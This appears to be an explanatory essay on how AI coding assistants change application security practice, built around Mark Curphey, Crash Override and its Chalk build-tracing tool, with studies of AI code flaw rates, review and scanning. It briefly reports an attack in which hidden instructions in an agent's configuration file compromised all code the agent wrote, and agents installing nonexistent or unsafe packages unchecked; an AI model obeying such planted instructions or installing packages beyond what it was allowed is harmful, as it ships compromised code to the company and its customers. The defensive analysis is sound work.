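# Mark Curphey on how AI coding assistants change application security practice

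## Who is Mark Curphey, and what has he said about AI coding assistants?

Mark Curphey is a software security specialist who founded OWASP, the open community behind much of the standard guidance on web application security. In 2022 he co-founded Crash Override, a New York company that sells tools for tracking how organisations build their software, including the part AI writes. His field is application security (AppSec), the work of finding, fixing and preventing security flaws in an organisation's software. AI coding assistants are tools based on language models that suggest, write or change code. They have unsettled AppSec because most of its habits date from when people wrote the code and other people could more or less keep up with reading it.

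Few remarks about AI coding assistants can be traced to Curphey. They need precise attribution because it is easy to credit him with things that his company, its investors or a sympathetic journalist wrote.

### What an AppSec team does

In the notes to *Creating Better Security Guidance and Code with LLMs* (2026), a Security Weekly podcast episode with Curphey as its guest, the host Mike Shema picks out a SQL injection flaw in FortiClient EMS, a product of the security company Fortinet. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. An injection flaw arises when a program builds a query by pasting in text from outside, so an attacker can type a fragment of SQL where the program expects, say, a name, and the database will run it. Attackers could exploit this flaw without logging in. Developers introduced it in version 7.4.4 while refactoring (reorganising existing code without meaning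 to change what it does), and Fortinet patched it in the next release.

An AppSec team has several chances to stop something like that. The first is developer training, before anyone writes the query. A developer who has learned about injection will pass the outside text to the database as a separate parameter, which the database treats as data and never as a command. Written guidance teaches much the same thing. Then, before a change joins the main body of code, a colleague reads it in code review. A reviewer who knows the pattern might well notice the pasted text, but could also miss it, because a refactoring can touch hundreds of lines without being meant to change what the code does, and attention flags.

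Static analysis (SAST) automates part of that reading by scanning the source code for flaws without running it. To find an injection flaw, a typical scanner follows outside text from where it enters the program to where it reaches a database query, and raises an alert if nothing on the way makes the text safe. Scanners avoid the lapses in attention that human reviewers have, but they raise many false alarms that somebody has to sort through.

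Software composition analysis (SCA) checks code that the organisation did not write. Modern applications rely heavily on open-source packages, and an SCA tool compares the packages and versions in use with lists of published vulnerabilities. Developers can run simple versions of this check themselves with tools that OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* recommends, such as npm audit for JavaScript and govulncheck for Go. Because SCA looks up published vulnerabilities, it could not have warned Fortinet about a new bug in its own code.

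Penetration testing comes at the end of the development process, when testers attack the running application much as an intruder would, for instance by typing fragments of SQL into a login form. Getting in proves that the flaw is real, but the proof often comes late and applies only to the version tested.

### From completing lines to working as agents

Early coding assistants were an advanced form of autocomplete. In the preview of Copilot that GitHub released in 2021, a developer would start a line or write a comment describing a function, and the tool would suggest a continuation that the developer could accept, edit or ignore. With chat assistants, developers began describing a whole problem and pasting in the code the assistant returned, but a person still handled every piece of code before it entered the project.

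An agent takes a whole task, while an autocomplete tool finishes a line of code. Asked to fix a bug or add a page, an agent such as Claude Code can read the project, edit several files, run commands and tests, read the errors and try again. It may also install packages. OWASP's cheat sheet warns developers not to blindly run an install command for a package suggested by an AI, because the package may not exist or may be unsafe. With an autocomplete tool, the developer has to type the command and can check the package first. An agent with the right permissions can run the command on its own, so the package has to be checked some other way.

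In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding", which now commonly means accepting AI-written code without reading or understanding it. An engineer who hands a task to an agent but reads every line of the result is not vibe coding in this sense. Security analysts often worry most about vibe coding by people who are not engineers. Forrester's *Secure Vibe Coding* raises the possibility of product managers and designers vibe-coding a mobile banking application, and the firm judged that the practice was not yet ready for business software.

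The share of code written by AI varies widely between companies. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that AI generated between 70% and 90% of its code, and that Boris Cherny, the head of its Claude Code product, had not written a line by hand in months. Spotify's co-chief executive said in February 2026 that the company's best developers had not written any code by hand since December. Fortune contrasted these examples with recent troubles at Amazon, and suggested that large enterprises with old and tangled systems may find such gains harder to copy, since one bad deployment there can affect millions of customers. Crash Override is targeting enterprises of that size.

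*When Code Is Cheap, What Happens to AppSec?*, from PentesterLab, a company that trains security testers, raises awkward questions for AppSec teams. It asks what secure coding training is for if the people shipping features no longer type most of the code, and what happens to code review when code arrives faster than humans can read it. It also asks what future penetration testers have if their job is mostly running tools that can now run themselves. Curphey has spent his career in this field, both writing guidance and selling scanners.

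### From OWASP to Crash Override

Curphey started OWASP, the Open Web Application Security Project, in 2001, although both Crash Override and The Application Security Podcast date its founding to 2002. One of its first products was a free guide to building secure web applications. He later returned to the organisation, standing for its board in 2022 and winning a seat.

In between, he moved into selling products. He was an early employee of the security firm Foundstone and led its services team after McAfee bought the company. He later ran the team behind Microsoft's subscription programme for developers. He then founded SourceClear, which was the first company devoted purely to software composition analysis tools, according to his Security Weekly biography. Veracode, a larger application security vendor, bought SourceClear in 2018. Curphey later co-founded Open Raven, a data classification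 company.

He founded Crash Override in 2022 with John Viega, who co-wrote *Building Secure Software*, one of the first books on the subject for developers. Viega is chief executive and Curphey is chief marketing officer. According to *RSAC 2026 Innovation Sandbox*, a profile of the company by the security vendor NSFOCUS, the two men interviewed hundreds of security chiefs and heads of engineering and concluded that building yet another scanner was the wrong approach. This is a striking position because one of the company's co-founders had sold a scanner. An essay on the company's blog argues that a tool must solve an urgent problem for developers first, and help the security team as a side effect, if it is to spread widely. The blogger Hasnain quotes the essay with approval in *Building security tools is the wrong approach*. The essay advises the industry to "stop building security tools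 and start building developer tools".

Crash Override calls the resulting product an engineering relationship management platform, by analogy with the customer databases that sales teams use. It relies on build inspection, which records what was built, from which code, by whom and with which tools. The recording happens inside the build pipeline, the automated steps that turn source code into running software. The company announced a $28 million seed round in a release dated 15 July 2025, not in August as NSFOCUS reports. GV (formerly Google Ventures) and SYN Ventures led the round, and Blackstone's investment arm and Bessemer Venture Partners joined it. In March 2026 the company was one of ten finalists in the Innovation Sandbox, a start-up contest at the RSAC security conference.

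Crash Override's home page now leads with AI. The company offers to show customers which AI tools their developers use, which teams are adopting them and where the resulting code ends up, and it promises security staff the controls to manage the risk. Curphey has a commercial interest in the subject because his company sells a remedy for the problem he describes and he is in charge of its marketing.

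### His statements in date order

The record begins on 5 September 2023, when Curphey and Viega appeared on The Application Security Podcast's *Mark Curphey and John Viega* (2023) to explain Chalk, their company's open-source tool for tagging software so that its owner can trace it later. The podcast's summary does not mention AI. The problems it lists were mostly those of large firms, which could not tell who owned a piece of code or which version was running when something broke, and which struggled to decide which alerts to handle first. Curphey also called on companies to support the open-source projects they depend on.

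Crash Override's founders were describing lost ownership and untraceable versions well before agents were common, so they did not invent their diagnosis to take advantage of interest in AI coding. But the company also had its remedy before the AI problem arrived, which gives it a strong incentive to conclude that the new problem calls for the same remedy.

The funding announcement of July 2025 contained much the same argument, but it does not quote Curphey. Viega talked about outages, and about companies that bring 30 people into a call to work out what a system is, who owns it and what changed. Among the investors, Erik Nordlander of GV warned that the "explosion of LLM-derived code" could introduce new vulnerabilities, and Jay Leek of SYN Ventures said that generative AI was forcing organisations to rethink how they govern engineering. On AI, the company itself said only that Ocular, a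 scanning framework contributed by Blackstone, would help it analyse AI-generated code.

He did speak for the company soon afterwards, in Techstrong TV's *CrashOverride Cofounder Mark Curphey on Using ERM Platforms to Tame DevOps Chaos*. Techstrong TV described the interview as an explanation of how platforms like his would bring some order to DevOps, the practice of running software development and operations as one process. Its description did not mention AI.

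Curphey's clearest statement about AI coding, which is harder to place in the sequence, appears in Fast Company's *5 reasons AI-assisted coding could break your business*. He told the writer that "AI is accelerating everything" and that a company without insight into what is being built, by whom, or where it is going is "scaling chaos with no controls".

Curphey told Fast Company that output is speeding up while managers' knowledge of it is not. The gaps he listed are close to the ones he and Viega were discussing in 2023, so on this account AI makes an existing problem bigger. He did not tell the magazine that AI writes worse code than people do, or that assistants introduce particular kinds of flaw. His claim is compatible with AI-written code being, line for line, as safe as any other. A company could also close all the gaps Curphey listed, know exactly which agent wrote which function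 for which team, and still ship code with a SQL injection vulnerability.

The Fast Company writer used the quotation to support their own passage on "shadow engineering", in which developers adopt AI tools without any policy and without their leaders' knowledge. NSFOCUS credits Crash Override with defining the term as development and deployment that is outside central control, unapproved and hard to track. The writer then recommended Crash Override for seeing how an organisation uses AI, alongside Jellyfish, which ties development work to business goals, and Codacy, which monitors code quality. The article is therefore weak independent support for Curphey's view, though it is good evidence of what his view was.

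His most recent traceable appearance was on 17 March 2026, in episode 374 of Security Weekly's show *Application Security Weekly*. Curphey described updating the documentation for writing secure code in the Go programming language and using language models to recreate one of his own start-ups. He also prompted his agents through a live demonstration. Security Weekly does not name the start-up or say how complete the copy was, so the exercise does not show whether, for example, a composition analysis product has become cheap to rebuild. It does show that Curphey builds software with these tools himself, unlike critics who only warn about them.

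Security Weekly summarizes the conversation as largely about documentation. It says that language models do not innovate on their own and rely on their training data, so there ought to be authoritative sources for what secure code looks like. It also says that instructions to a model have to be clear and precise enough to produce something useful. The summary covers a discussion between several people, so not every point in it can be attributed to Curphey. As an example of the reasoning, if most of the database code a model learned from inserts outside text directly into queries, the model is liable to do the same, and putting current, exact guidance in the prompt is one way to steer it towards parameters instead. Outdated guidance could now mislead both the developer who reads it and the model that works from it.

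In his traceable statements, Curphey does not estimate how often AI-written code is flawed, say whether human reviewers can keep pace with agents, or use the term "vibe coding."

His emphasis seems to have shifted. In Fast Company he discussed what a company knows about its code after it is written. By March 2026 he was discussing what a developer or model has to work from beforehand, which is much closer to OWASP's early work. It would be rash to conclude that he changed his mind, because the evidence is a short quotation in a business magazine and a summary of a technical podcast, and a speaker will naturally talk about management to managers and about Go to programmers. The two concerns are also compatible, since a team can give its agents better instructions and still want a record of what they built, which Crash Override still sells.

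## Does AI-generated code bring in more vulnerabilities, and can review and training catch them?

Curphey has made no traceable statement on whether AI-written code has more flaws than human code, whether reviewers can catch them, or how much security training developers now need. His closest remarks are an undated comment to Fast Company that "AI is accelerating everything" and, on training, a Security Weekly interview of 17 March 2026 about secure coding documentation. Research on flaws therefore cannot prove him right or wrong about them, but it is relevant to his comment about speed, because a company that ships more code can end up with more flaws even if its code is no worse than before.

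### Flaw rates and flaw totals

People who argue about AI-written code often quote the rate of security flaws, such as the number per thousand lines, and draw a conclusion about the total number in everything a company ships. The rate and the total can move in opposite directions.

Suppose a company's developers write 100,000 lines of code a year, with one security flaw in every 1,000 lines, so the company ships 100 flaws a year. If it then adopts an AI assistant that halves the flaw rate to one in every 2,000 lines but triples the amount of code to 300,000 lines, it ships 150 flaws a year, 50% more than before. With three times as much code, the flaw rate would have to fall by two-thirds to keep the total at 100.

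So a developer can be right that the assistant writes safer code than colleagues do, even if the head of security is also right that things are getting worse. Flaws per line is also an unreliable measure, because an assistant that writes 200 lines for a job a person would do in 100 can halve the rate without removing any flaws.

The amount of extra code companies produce is harder to determine than the debate suggests. In organisations that have adopted AI coding tools, AI writes about half of all committed code, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). That share doesn't show whether the total amount of code has grown. If developers use an assistant to write the same software in less time, AI can write half of the code without increasing the total.

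*The VibeSec Reckoning*, an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, cites some broader counts of vulnerabilities. Black Duck, a vendor of composition analysis tools, found that the average number per codebase had risen by 107% in a year. But its annual report covers known vulnerabilities in open-source components, so the rise may be due as much to the packages teams added and to what researchers disclosed that year as to code written by AI assistants. The article also cites a Georgia Tech project that traced 35 newly published vulnerabilities to AI-generated code in March 2026. That is a tiny share of the thousands published every month, but it is a minimum, because the researchers can count only the cases where they can tell that AI wrote the code.

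Most companies have the same problem with their own software. If a company does not record which code came from an assistant, it cannot tell whether that code is better or worse than the rest, so Curphey's complaint about missing knowledge seems well founded to me on this point.

### What the tests compared

The most quoted number in this debate is Veracode's finding that language models introduced a vulnerability in 45% of test cases. Veracode sells code scanners and bought Curphey's earlier company, SourceClear. *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) describes the test, in which Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 pieces of unfinished code that could be completed securely or insecurely. It then checked the completed code with its own static analysis tool. Of the languages tested, the models did worst in Java. They failed 86% of the time to prevent cross-site scripting,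 a flaw that lets an attacker plant a script in a web page so that it runs in other visitors' browsers.

Veracode's 45% failure rate comes from tasks chosen because they could be done insecurely. Most code that developers write in a day, such as a date format or a menu, offers no such opportunity, so it does not follow that 45% of all AI-written code is insecure. Veracode also did not test human developers, so its figure can't show whether the models did better or worse than people would. Professionals working at normal speed, with no reminders about security, might have failed half of these tasks, which would make the models slightly better, or a fifth, which would make the models far worse.

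*Asleep at the Keyboard?*, the first well-known study of the subject, also had no human control group. In the paper, which first appeared in 2021, Pearce and colleagues wrote 89 scenarios around dangerous types of flaw and had GitHub Copilot complete them. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable.

Veracode has since repeated its test on 11 new models from summer 2026, using 80 tasks, and the results were surprisingly similar. The average pass rate across all models tested is now 56%, up from 55% at the start, while almost all of the code compiles. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%, and six of the eleven scored between 50% and 53%. eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* gives 62% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The pass rate on cross-site scripting was 15%, as Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026) shows, and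 model size made almost no difference to overall scores, with large models averaging 53% and medium and small ones 51%.

Veracode says the models failed nearly 44% of the time "when given no security-specific guidance". That test resembles a vibe coder asking for a login page without mentioning security more closely than it resembles a team that has given the agent its security rules. Trent (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* that models that reason before answering did somewhat better than those that do not, 56% against 51%. So at least some of the failures may happen because models don't apply security knowledge they already have.

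I would not give much weight to small differences on the leaderboard. MSP Channel's *Why LLMs are plateauing* reports that OpenAI's older GPT-5 reasoning models scored 70% or more on Veracode's tests, higher than the 2026 winner's score. Either OpenAI's models got slightly worse at this, or a difference of a few points means little.

The laboratory results are also in some tension with what analysts see in the field. According to the summary of SC Media's podcast episode *Checking in on the State of Appsec in 2025*, with the analysts Sandy Carielli and Janet Worthington, old flaws such as SQL injection and cross-site scripting seem to be becoming less common, even with language models writing code alongside people. One possible explanation is that many modern web frameworks neutralise scripts by default, so generated code that omits this step in an isolated function may do no harm inside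 a real application. If that is right, Veracode's result on cross-site scripting overstates the danger to companies that use such frameworks.

Agents rarely stop at a first draft. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) tested what happens when a model keeps revising, putting 400 code samples through 40 rounds of supposed improvements with four styles of prompt. Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. Philippaerts teaches this result to developers in *Building secure applications in the age of AI agents* as a warning about AI revisions. The experiment compared AI code only with earlier versions of the same code, so it gives a reason to distrust unsupervised revision but cannot show that a person making the same number of changes would have done better. Fortinet found that human refactoring also introduces flaws.

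The best-known studies with a human baseline are old. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C. The students with an assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the others, which the researchers considered a small effect. The two results differ on how much the assistant matters. Both studies used autocomplete-era assistants on small exercises, so they don't show how a 2026 agent compares with a professional developer.

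AI models fairly often try to install software packages that don't exist, a mistake people rarely make. Forrester cites research in which open-source models suggested nonexistent packages over 20% of the time and commercial models 5% of the time. These rates come from an earlier generation of models and may well have fallen. Attackers can publish malicious packages under the invented names and wait for developers to install them. OWASP warns that models also tend to recommend versions of real packages that were current when the models were trained, and researchers may have since found vulnerabilities in those versions.

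This evidence shows that models given no security instructions often make mistakes where the danger is well known, and that their average on Veracode's test has barely improved. It doesn't establish that AI-written code is worse, line for line, than what professionals write. But even if the rate of flaws only holds steady, a company's total will grow as the amount of code grows.

### Review when nobody wrote the code

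Code review has always depended on the author almost as much as on the reviewer. The author has worked through the problem and knows which part was awkward and which assumption might not hold, so a reviewer who finds a strange line can ask why it is there. When an agent wrote the code and the developer submitting it never worked through it, nobody can answer first-hand. The agent can produce an explanation, but the reviewer has to check that too.

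In Axios' *Corridor raises $5.4M, hires Alex Stamos as security leader* (2025), veteran security executive Alex Stamos said, "These people have no idea how the software works." He said they therefore cannot understand how someone might break it. Stamos was joining a start-up that sells AI security tools for developers. His remark fits amateurs who vibe code much better than an engineer who reads what the agent produces.

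But that distinction may be fading. Simon Willison, an experienced programmer, argued soon after the term appeared that vibe coding was very different from responsible work with AI. In May 2026, Willison (2026) described the "disturbing realization" that the two had begun to converge in his own work. If he finds the distinction hard to maintain after publicly insisting on it, a company should not assume that its busiest developers still observe it.

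More code also takes more time to review. Suppose a reviewer at the invented company can read 300 lines an hour with proper attention. The original 100,000 lines took about 333 hours a year to review, and the new total of 300,000 takes 1,000. If the company does not find the extra 667 hours, its reviewers must skip two-thirds of the code or give each line a third of the attention. Although the assistant has halved the flaw rate, review may then catch a smaller proportion of the flaws, and the number that reach customers could rise by more than half.

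Polished code makes this worse. Reviewers have long treated clumsy code as a clue, because someone who muddled the variable names may have muddled the security check too. Code that almost always compiles and looks tidy throughout gives them fewer hints about where to look more closely.

Many reviewers were already poor at finding security flaws before AI coding assistants arrived. RedMonk's *Tanya Janca on AI Slop, Vibe Coding, & the Future of AppSec* summarises the view of Janca, a secure coding trainer, that most developers "were never taught to review code for security in the first place". Janca has a commercial interest in this view because she sells courses, but it would be unreasonable to blame AI for every flaw that a hurried reviewer approves. James Wickett similarly said on Application Security Weekly that speed often troubles security teams because they have not invested enough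 in the basics.

In *The AI coding boom is creating security headaches for organizations*, Udinmwen (2026) reports a survey in which nearly all security chiefs worried about AI-generated code and a third said they still relied on manual review before launch. The survey does not show how many flaws those reviewers catch, which would be the most useful thing to know.

### AI reviewers

An obvious response is to have AI review the code. A model can review long stretches of code without fatigue, and a company can buy more model time as output grows. The idea predates today's agents. In early 2024, Itamar Friedman, whose company Qodo sells AI code review, described a system in which one model writes code and another criticises it. Friedman now argues, in Fortune's *In the age of vibe coding trust is the real bottleneck* (2026), that coding tools are designed to complete tasks rather than question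 them, so companies need a separate layer to decide what should ship.

Asking a model to review code for security flaws can help even when the same model wrote the code. Forrester's coding tool, Cursor, produced insecure code and ran a security review only when told to, which led Forrester to ask why it had needed telling. A model told to make a feature work may overlook a flaw that it would find if told to look for flaws. The better scores of reasoning models also suggest this. However, a model will presumably miss some of the same flaws in review that it missed when writing the code.

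The results so far are mixed. SC Media's *Conducting Secure Code Analysis with LLMs* discusses cases that range from models finding memory corruption bugs in open-source software to people spending "an inordinate amount of manual effort" on findings that were persuasive but wrong. A traditional scanner's mistakes often follow a pattern that an experienced person learns to dismiss in seconds. A language model can back up its mistake with a plausible account of how an attack would work, and a reviewer whose time is already scarce has to test it.

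CERIAS (2026), the information security centre at Purdue University, objects on more general grounds to vendors who treat the human as optional. It thinks that practices based on past experience are brittle against intelligent opponents who invent new attacks, and that language models rely on past experience in almost exactly this way. I am only partly persuaded. Attackers rarely need to invent anything, since companies still ship injection flaws, which have been familiar for decades. A reviewer that reliably caught old mistakes would be extremely valuable even if it never anticipated a new one. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* points out that models are also getting better at both finding and patching vulnerabilities. Attackers benefit from that too, so a company that doesn't run an AI reviewer over its code may be letting them find its vulnerabilities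 first.

A harder problem for AI reviewers is that some flaws aren't visible in the code. For example, a page might show an invoice to any customer who is logged in. The query is safe and the login works, but whether there is a flaw depends on whether customers are supposed to see each other's invoices. That rule may appear only in a contract, or only a product manager may know it. According to RedMonk's summary of the Janca interview, language models struggle with security decisions when they lack context, as they would here. Human reviewers miss such flaws too, but one who works at the company can often guess the rule or knows whom to ask, while a model needs someone to have written it down.

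For now, AI reviewers seem best used for a first pass over all the code, so that people can spend their limited time on permissions, payments and other areas where they can't tell from the code alone what the correct behavior is. Letting the same agent repeatedly fix whatever it finds is riskier. Shukla and colleagues saw critical flaws increase with a similar procedure.

### Do developers need less security training, or more?

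Traditional secure coding courses teach developers to avoid mistakes as they write code. If an agent writes the code, it makes some sense to teach the agent. OpenSSF (2025), an industry foundation for open-source security, publishes a guide to doing this through instruction files, which an assistant reads before it starts work. It recommends keeping the instructions short, specific and actionable. A single line requiring parameterized database queries applies to every query the agent writes, so no developer has to remember the rule from a course. PentesterLab asks whether security engineers should now spend more time improving these files and less time reviewing source code.

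The podcast episode *LLM AppSec Disruption, Limitations of AI in Security, AppSec Oversight* describes security companies losing billions of dollars in value as some investors began to believe that the leading models might eventually write perfectly secure code. If they did, developers would no longer need training to spot injection flaws. But share prices are weak evidence about software, and a 56% pass rate is far from perfect.

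On the other side, Matias Madou argues in Stack Overflow's *AI code means more critical thinking not less* (2025) that AI code demands more judgement from developers. Madou co-founded Secure Code Warrior, which sells security training, but the argument does not depend on that commercial interest. Developers make a security decision each time they accept or reject an agent's work, and they decide badly if they don't know what a flaw looks like. Philippaerts lists symptoms such as developers who deploy AI code unmodified, cannot explain its security implications, and believe that the AI applies good practice automatically. The list also includes higher incident rates in teams with many junior staff, but inexperienced teams probably had more incidents before AI as well.

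Perry and colleagues offer a little experimental support, having found that participants who trusted the assistant less and put more effort into their prompts produced code with fewer vulnerabilities. This is a correlation among 47 people, and the more skilled participants may also have been the more suspicious ones. A better experiment would give trained and untrained developers the same AI-written code with planted flaws and count how many each group caught. Without such results, both sides are arguing mostly from what seems plausible. In SC Media's *Why Does It Matter Who or What Created the Code?*, in June 2026, Madou discussed how hard it is to find good metrics for secure code.

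I think the answer depends on the flaw. SQL injection has a standard fix, so an instruction file can replace a good deal of training if someone who understands the problem writes the file and keeps it current. Then only a few specialists need that knowledge, instead of every developer. The flaw in the invoice page has no standard fix, so developers who approve that kind of code need to think about who should be allowed to do what. This matters more than before because they no longer work through the question while writing the code.

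Secure coding courses were never meant for the product managers and designers whom Forrester imagined building a banking application, and few of these people are likely to become competent reviewers after an afternoon of training. A company that wants them to build software will have to put security rules into their tools or have an engineer check the result before customers can reach it.

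## Can existing security tools keep up, and what does Curphey propose instead?

Security scanners can run about as fast as AI coding assistants write. Crash Override claims that its platform scans a million lines of code in three to four minutes (Cankurt, 2026, *Crash Override*), and a company with more code can rent more machines. But people still have to sort through the results. *The Agentic SDLC*, a paper from the insurer GEICO (Anderson, 2026), cites an evaluation of static analysis in which only 35.7% of findings were real flaws. At that rate, a list of 10,000 findings would include 6,430 false alarms.

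Anderson also cites data from the security vendor Arnica, which found that developers dismiss 65% of the issues AI flags in code review. Anderson concludes that review at that rate has "functionally ceased to exist" as a security control. That conclusion goes too far, because Anderson does not report how many of the dismissed issues were real. If AI reviewers raise false alarms as often as the static analysis tools did, developers may be right to dismiss that many.

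Scanners also miss some problems that more computing power won't help them find. Static analysis tends to miss flaws that depend on timing or on how several services behave together. Composition analysis won't flag a malicious package that an attacker has just registered, so OWASP also advises companies to block any package newer than a set age.

### Curphey's complaint about scanners

Before starting Crash Override, Curphey and Viega asked people across the industry about their biggest AppSec problem. The usual answer, Curphey told The Application Security Podcast in 2023, was "I don't know what to work on now, next or never." Every tool produced large numbers of alerts, and some companies relied on a person with a clipboard to rank them, someone who knew which applications faced the internet and which held personal data.

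One early customer, a gaming company, had 6,300 code repositories and ran Dependabot, a tool that flags vulnerable dependencies, in all of them. It did not know which repositories were left over from hackathons. Curphey described finding the hundred or so that were deployed, then those that handled personal data, and then the code's owners. During the emergency over a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging component, another company had to send someone around to find out where it was running. Its composition analysis tool could list the repositories that used Log4j but could not show which had reached production.

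According to NSFOCUS, the founders concluded that building new scanners was the wrong approach. The remarks that can be traced to Curphey himself are milder. In the same podcast, he described raising money for ZAP, an open-source scanner that probes running web applications, and said he hoped to fund about ten people to work on it full-time. He called scanners of this kind "incredibly noisy" and wanted ZAP to use the source code to decide where to probe. He seems to object to scanning without knowing what matters, which is a narrower complaint than rejecting new scanners altogether.

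He was harsher about how scanners shape the industry's priorities. The OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of web application risks, draws heavily on scanning data, so the flaws that tools find most often become the official priorities, and consultants then learn to look for the same flaws. Curphey called this circular and said security chiefs considered other problems bigger. The criticism also applies to Veracode's tests of AI-written code, whose failure rates leave out any flaw the company's own scanner cannot detect.

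### How Chalk follows software into production

Curphey's remedy in 2023 was Chalk, the company's open-source tagging tool. Suppose a team packages a payments service with Docker, which bundles a program and everything it needs into a container. The team can set its build server so that the usual Docker command calls Chalk, which then calls Docker, and developers can work as before. During the build, Chalk records the commit (the saved change the code came from), its author, the dependencies and the build environment, according to Crash Override (2026).

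Chalk then embeds a small block of text, the chalk mark, in the finished container. The sample mark in Crash Override's documentation, *Chalk*, contains an identifier, a cryptographic fingerprint of the file and a digital signature. The program ignores the mark when it runs. Chalk can send the fuller record to the company's own storage, where the identifier links it to the container.

If the payments service fails in production, an engineer can read the mark from its container and trace it to the exact commit. NSFOCUS reports that Chalk also reads the repository's ownership files to identify the responsible developer. Chalk can also change the container's start-up command to launch a background process that reports where the service is running and what it connects to. Curphey told the podcast that a service connecting to a relational database probably handles personal data, which gives the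 security team a reason to look at it sooner.

The company calls the mark tamperproof, but a signature only lets someone detect that a mark has changed. It does not stop an attacker from deleting the mark. Chalk also "fails open", meaning that if a build fails, Chalk reruns it without intervening. This is sensible because developers would soon remove a tool that broke their builds, and Viega said that almost any friction was enough to derail earlier attempts. But unmarked software can then reach production. A team that takes a missing mark as proof that code is not in use could switch off scanning for a live service.

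Chalk also produces an SBOM, a list of the components in a piece of software. Many SBOMs are generated from a manifest, the file where developers declare the components they intend to include. If a build script downloads another package, the manifest won't list it, but a tool running inside the build can. Crash Override emphasizes this difference, which matters when AI agents install packages themselves. Regulation gives companies another reason to produce SBOMs. Forrester's *The State Of Application Security, 2025* notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to generate one, and that US federal agencies can ask their suppliers for one.

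In Help Net Security's *Chalk* (October 2023), Curphey called automatic, signed supply chain reports a "huge" use for the tool. On the podcast, Viega more cynically recommended it to people who just want to tick boxes. According to its documentation, the tool offers Level 2 of SLSA, a standard for grading how well a company can prove where its software came from, but Cankurt credits it with the stricter Level 3.

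Engineering Relationship Management, the commercial product built on this, combines the records into a live catalogue of code, builds and deployments and a ledger of changes. It can also open tasks for teams, such as naming an owner for every repository. The product is pitched for much more than security because "developers don't care about security," as Curphey told the podcast when asked for his most controversial opinion.

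The product can detect only some of the shadow engineering, or unapproved development, that the company says it can expose. A tool in the official build pipeline can record everything that passes through it, including unapproved components, but not an application that a sales manager builds and publishes on a vibe-coding website. An unmarked container on the employer's own servers would at least look suspicious, but the sales manager's application may never reach those servers.

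### Recording what the AI wrote

Curphey has made no traceable statement about how to detect AI-written code, so these claims come from his company and its reviewers. NSFOCUS describes a system that looks for telltale patterns in the code and for network traffic from the build to AI providers. Cankurt describes a newer agent that runs on the developer's machine alongside tools such as Claude Code and Copilot. It records and signs the prompts, edits and resulting commits, so the company can trace a container back to the prompt behind it.

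The desktop agent looks like the better idea. Guessing from finished code whether AI wrote it is "barely better than a coin flip", according to Git AI, which makes a competing tool for recording AI code at its source. Good AI-written code won't necessarily look different from good human code, and a developer may have rewritten half of it.

Crash Override has many competitors here. Thoughtworks' *Entire CLI* (2026) describes a tool that stores agent sessions next to the commits they produced. One Thoughtworks team found it useful for seeing how colleagues prompt. Codacy's *Which AI Tools Are Your Devs Using?* offers an inventory of AI tools drawn from configuration files and code history. Sonar's *Autodetect AI Code* says Sonar is withdrawing a feature that detected AI-generated code in projects using GitHub Copilot, but gives no reason.

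A label that marks code as AI-written will also become less useful as AI writes more. If AI writes 90% of a company's code, inspecting that code first hardly narrows the security team's search. A fuller record could still be valuable. Anderson describes an attack in which hidden instructions in an agent's configuration file compromised all the code the agent generated. A company that discovered such a file would urgently need to know which code its agents had written while using it, and with a record of sessions it might find out within minutes.

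### How far the filter helps

Curphey calls the simplest use of Chalk "Prod or not". He told Help Net Security that once a company knows which code is in production, it can stop scanning most of its repositories and save money on licences.

A hypothetical company's scanners produce 10,000 findings, 30% of them in deployed code. Ignoring the rest leaves 3,000. If AI assistants then triple the amount of code, and the rate of findings and the deployed share stay the same, the scanners will produce 30,000 findings and the filter will leave 9,000, almost as many as the original 10,000. On the podcast, Curphey suggested that a company could discard about 90% of its findings. That would leave 1,000 at first, but the number would still triple to 3,000 when the code tripled.

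The share of code that gets deployed might change. The filter will remove a larger share of code than before if people mostly use assistants to make prototypes that never ship, and a smaller share if assistants help teams get more of their ideas to customers. Ignoring undeployed code is also somewhat risky, because an abandoned repository can contain a password that still works.

The filter also doesn't check whether the remaining code is safe. With a record like Chalk's, Fortinet could have traced its SQL injection flaw to a particular commit and build soon after learning of it, but the record would not have revealed the flaw beforehand. Cankurt advises buyers to pair Crash Override with a scanner, and the company seems to agree. Chalk can run the static analysis tool Semgrep during a build, and Ocular, the framework contributed by Blackstone, is designed to run other companies' scanners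 outside the build pipeline so that slow scans don't delay developers.

### AI scanners and automatic fixes

The most direct challenge to Curphey's approach comes from AI that finds flaws and writes the fixes, because a company that can fix everything cheaply has much less need to decide what to fix first. Anthropic introduced one such tool, Claude Code Security, in February 2026. TechRadar reports that about 50 organisations with early access to a more powerful Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities.

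So far, fixes are not keeping up. The Mythos figure averages 200 serious vulnerabilities per organisation, and TechRadar reports that efficiency at fixing them is slipping. Companies may also need more than one scanner. Three AI models that scanned the same code produced lists of bugs that barely overlapped (Smith, 2026, *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*). An article in teiss also reports very little overlap between what AI models and rule-based scanners find. Each extra tool catches flaws the others missed, but it also adds to the number of findings, which Curphey's interviewees were already complaining about.

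AI can also reduce the number of findings. Anderson cites a study in which the best AI filter removed 92.7% of false alarms but hid 22.25% of the real vulnerabilities. If 35.7% of the invented company's 10,000 findings are real, that filter would leave about 3,245, of which about 2,776 would be real. Curphey's filter leaves a similar number, 3,000, though only about 1,071 of those would be real. But the AI filter would hide about 794 real vulnerabilities, about 240 of them in deployed code, while Curphey's would keep every finding in deployed code if the deployment records are complete.

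A company could use both filters and end up with fewer than 1,000 findings. That seems more sensible than choosing one, as long as somebody regularly checks a sample of what the AI discarded.

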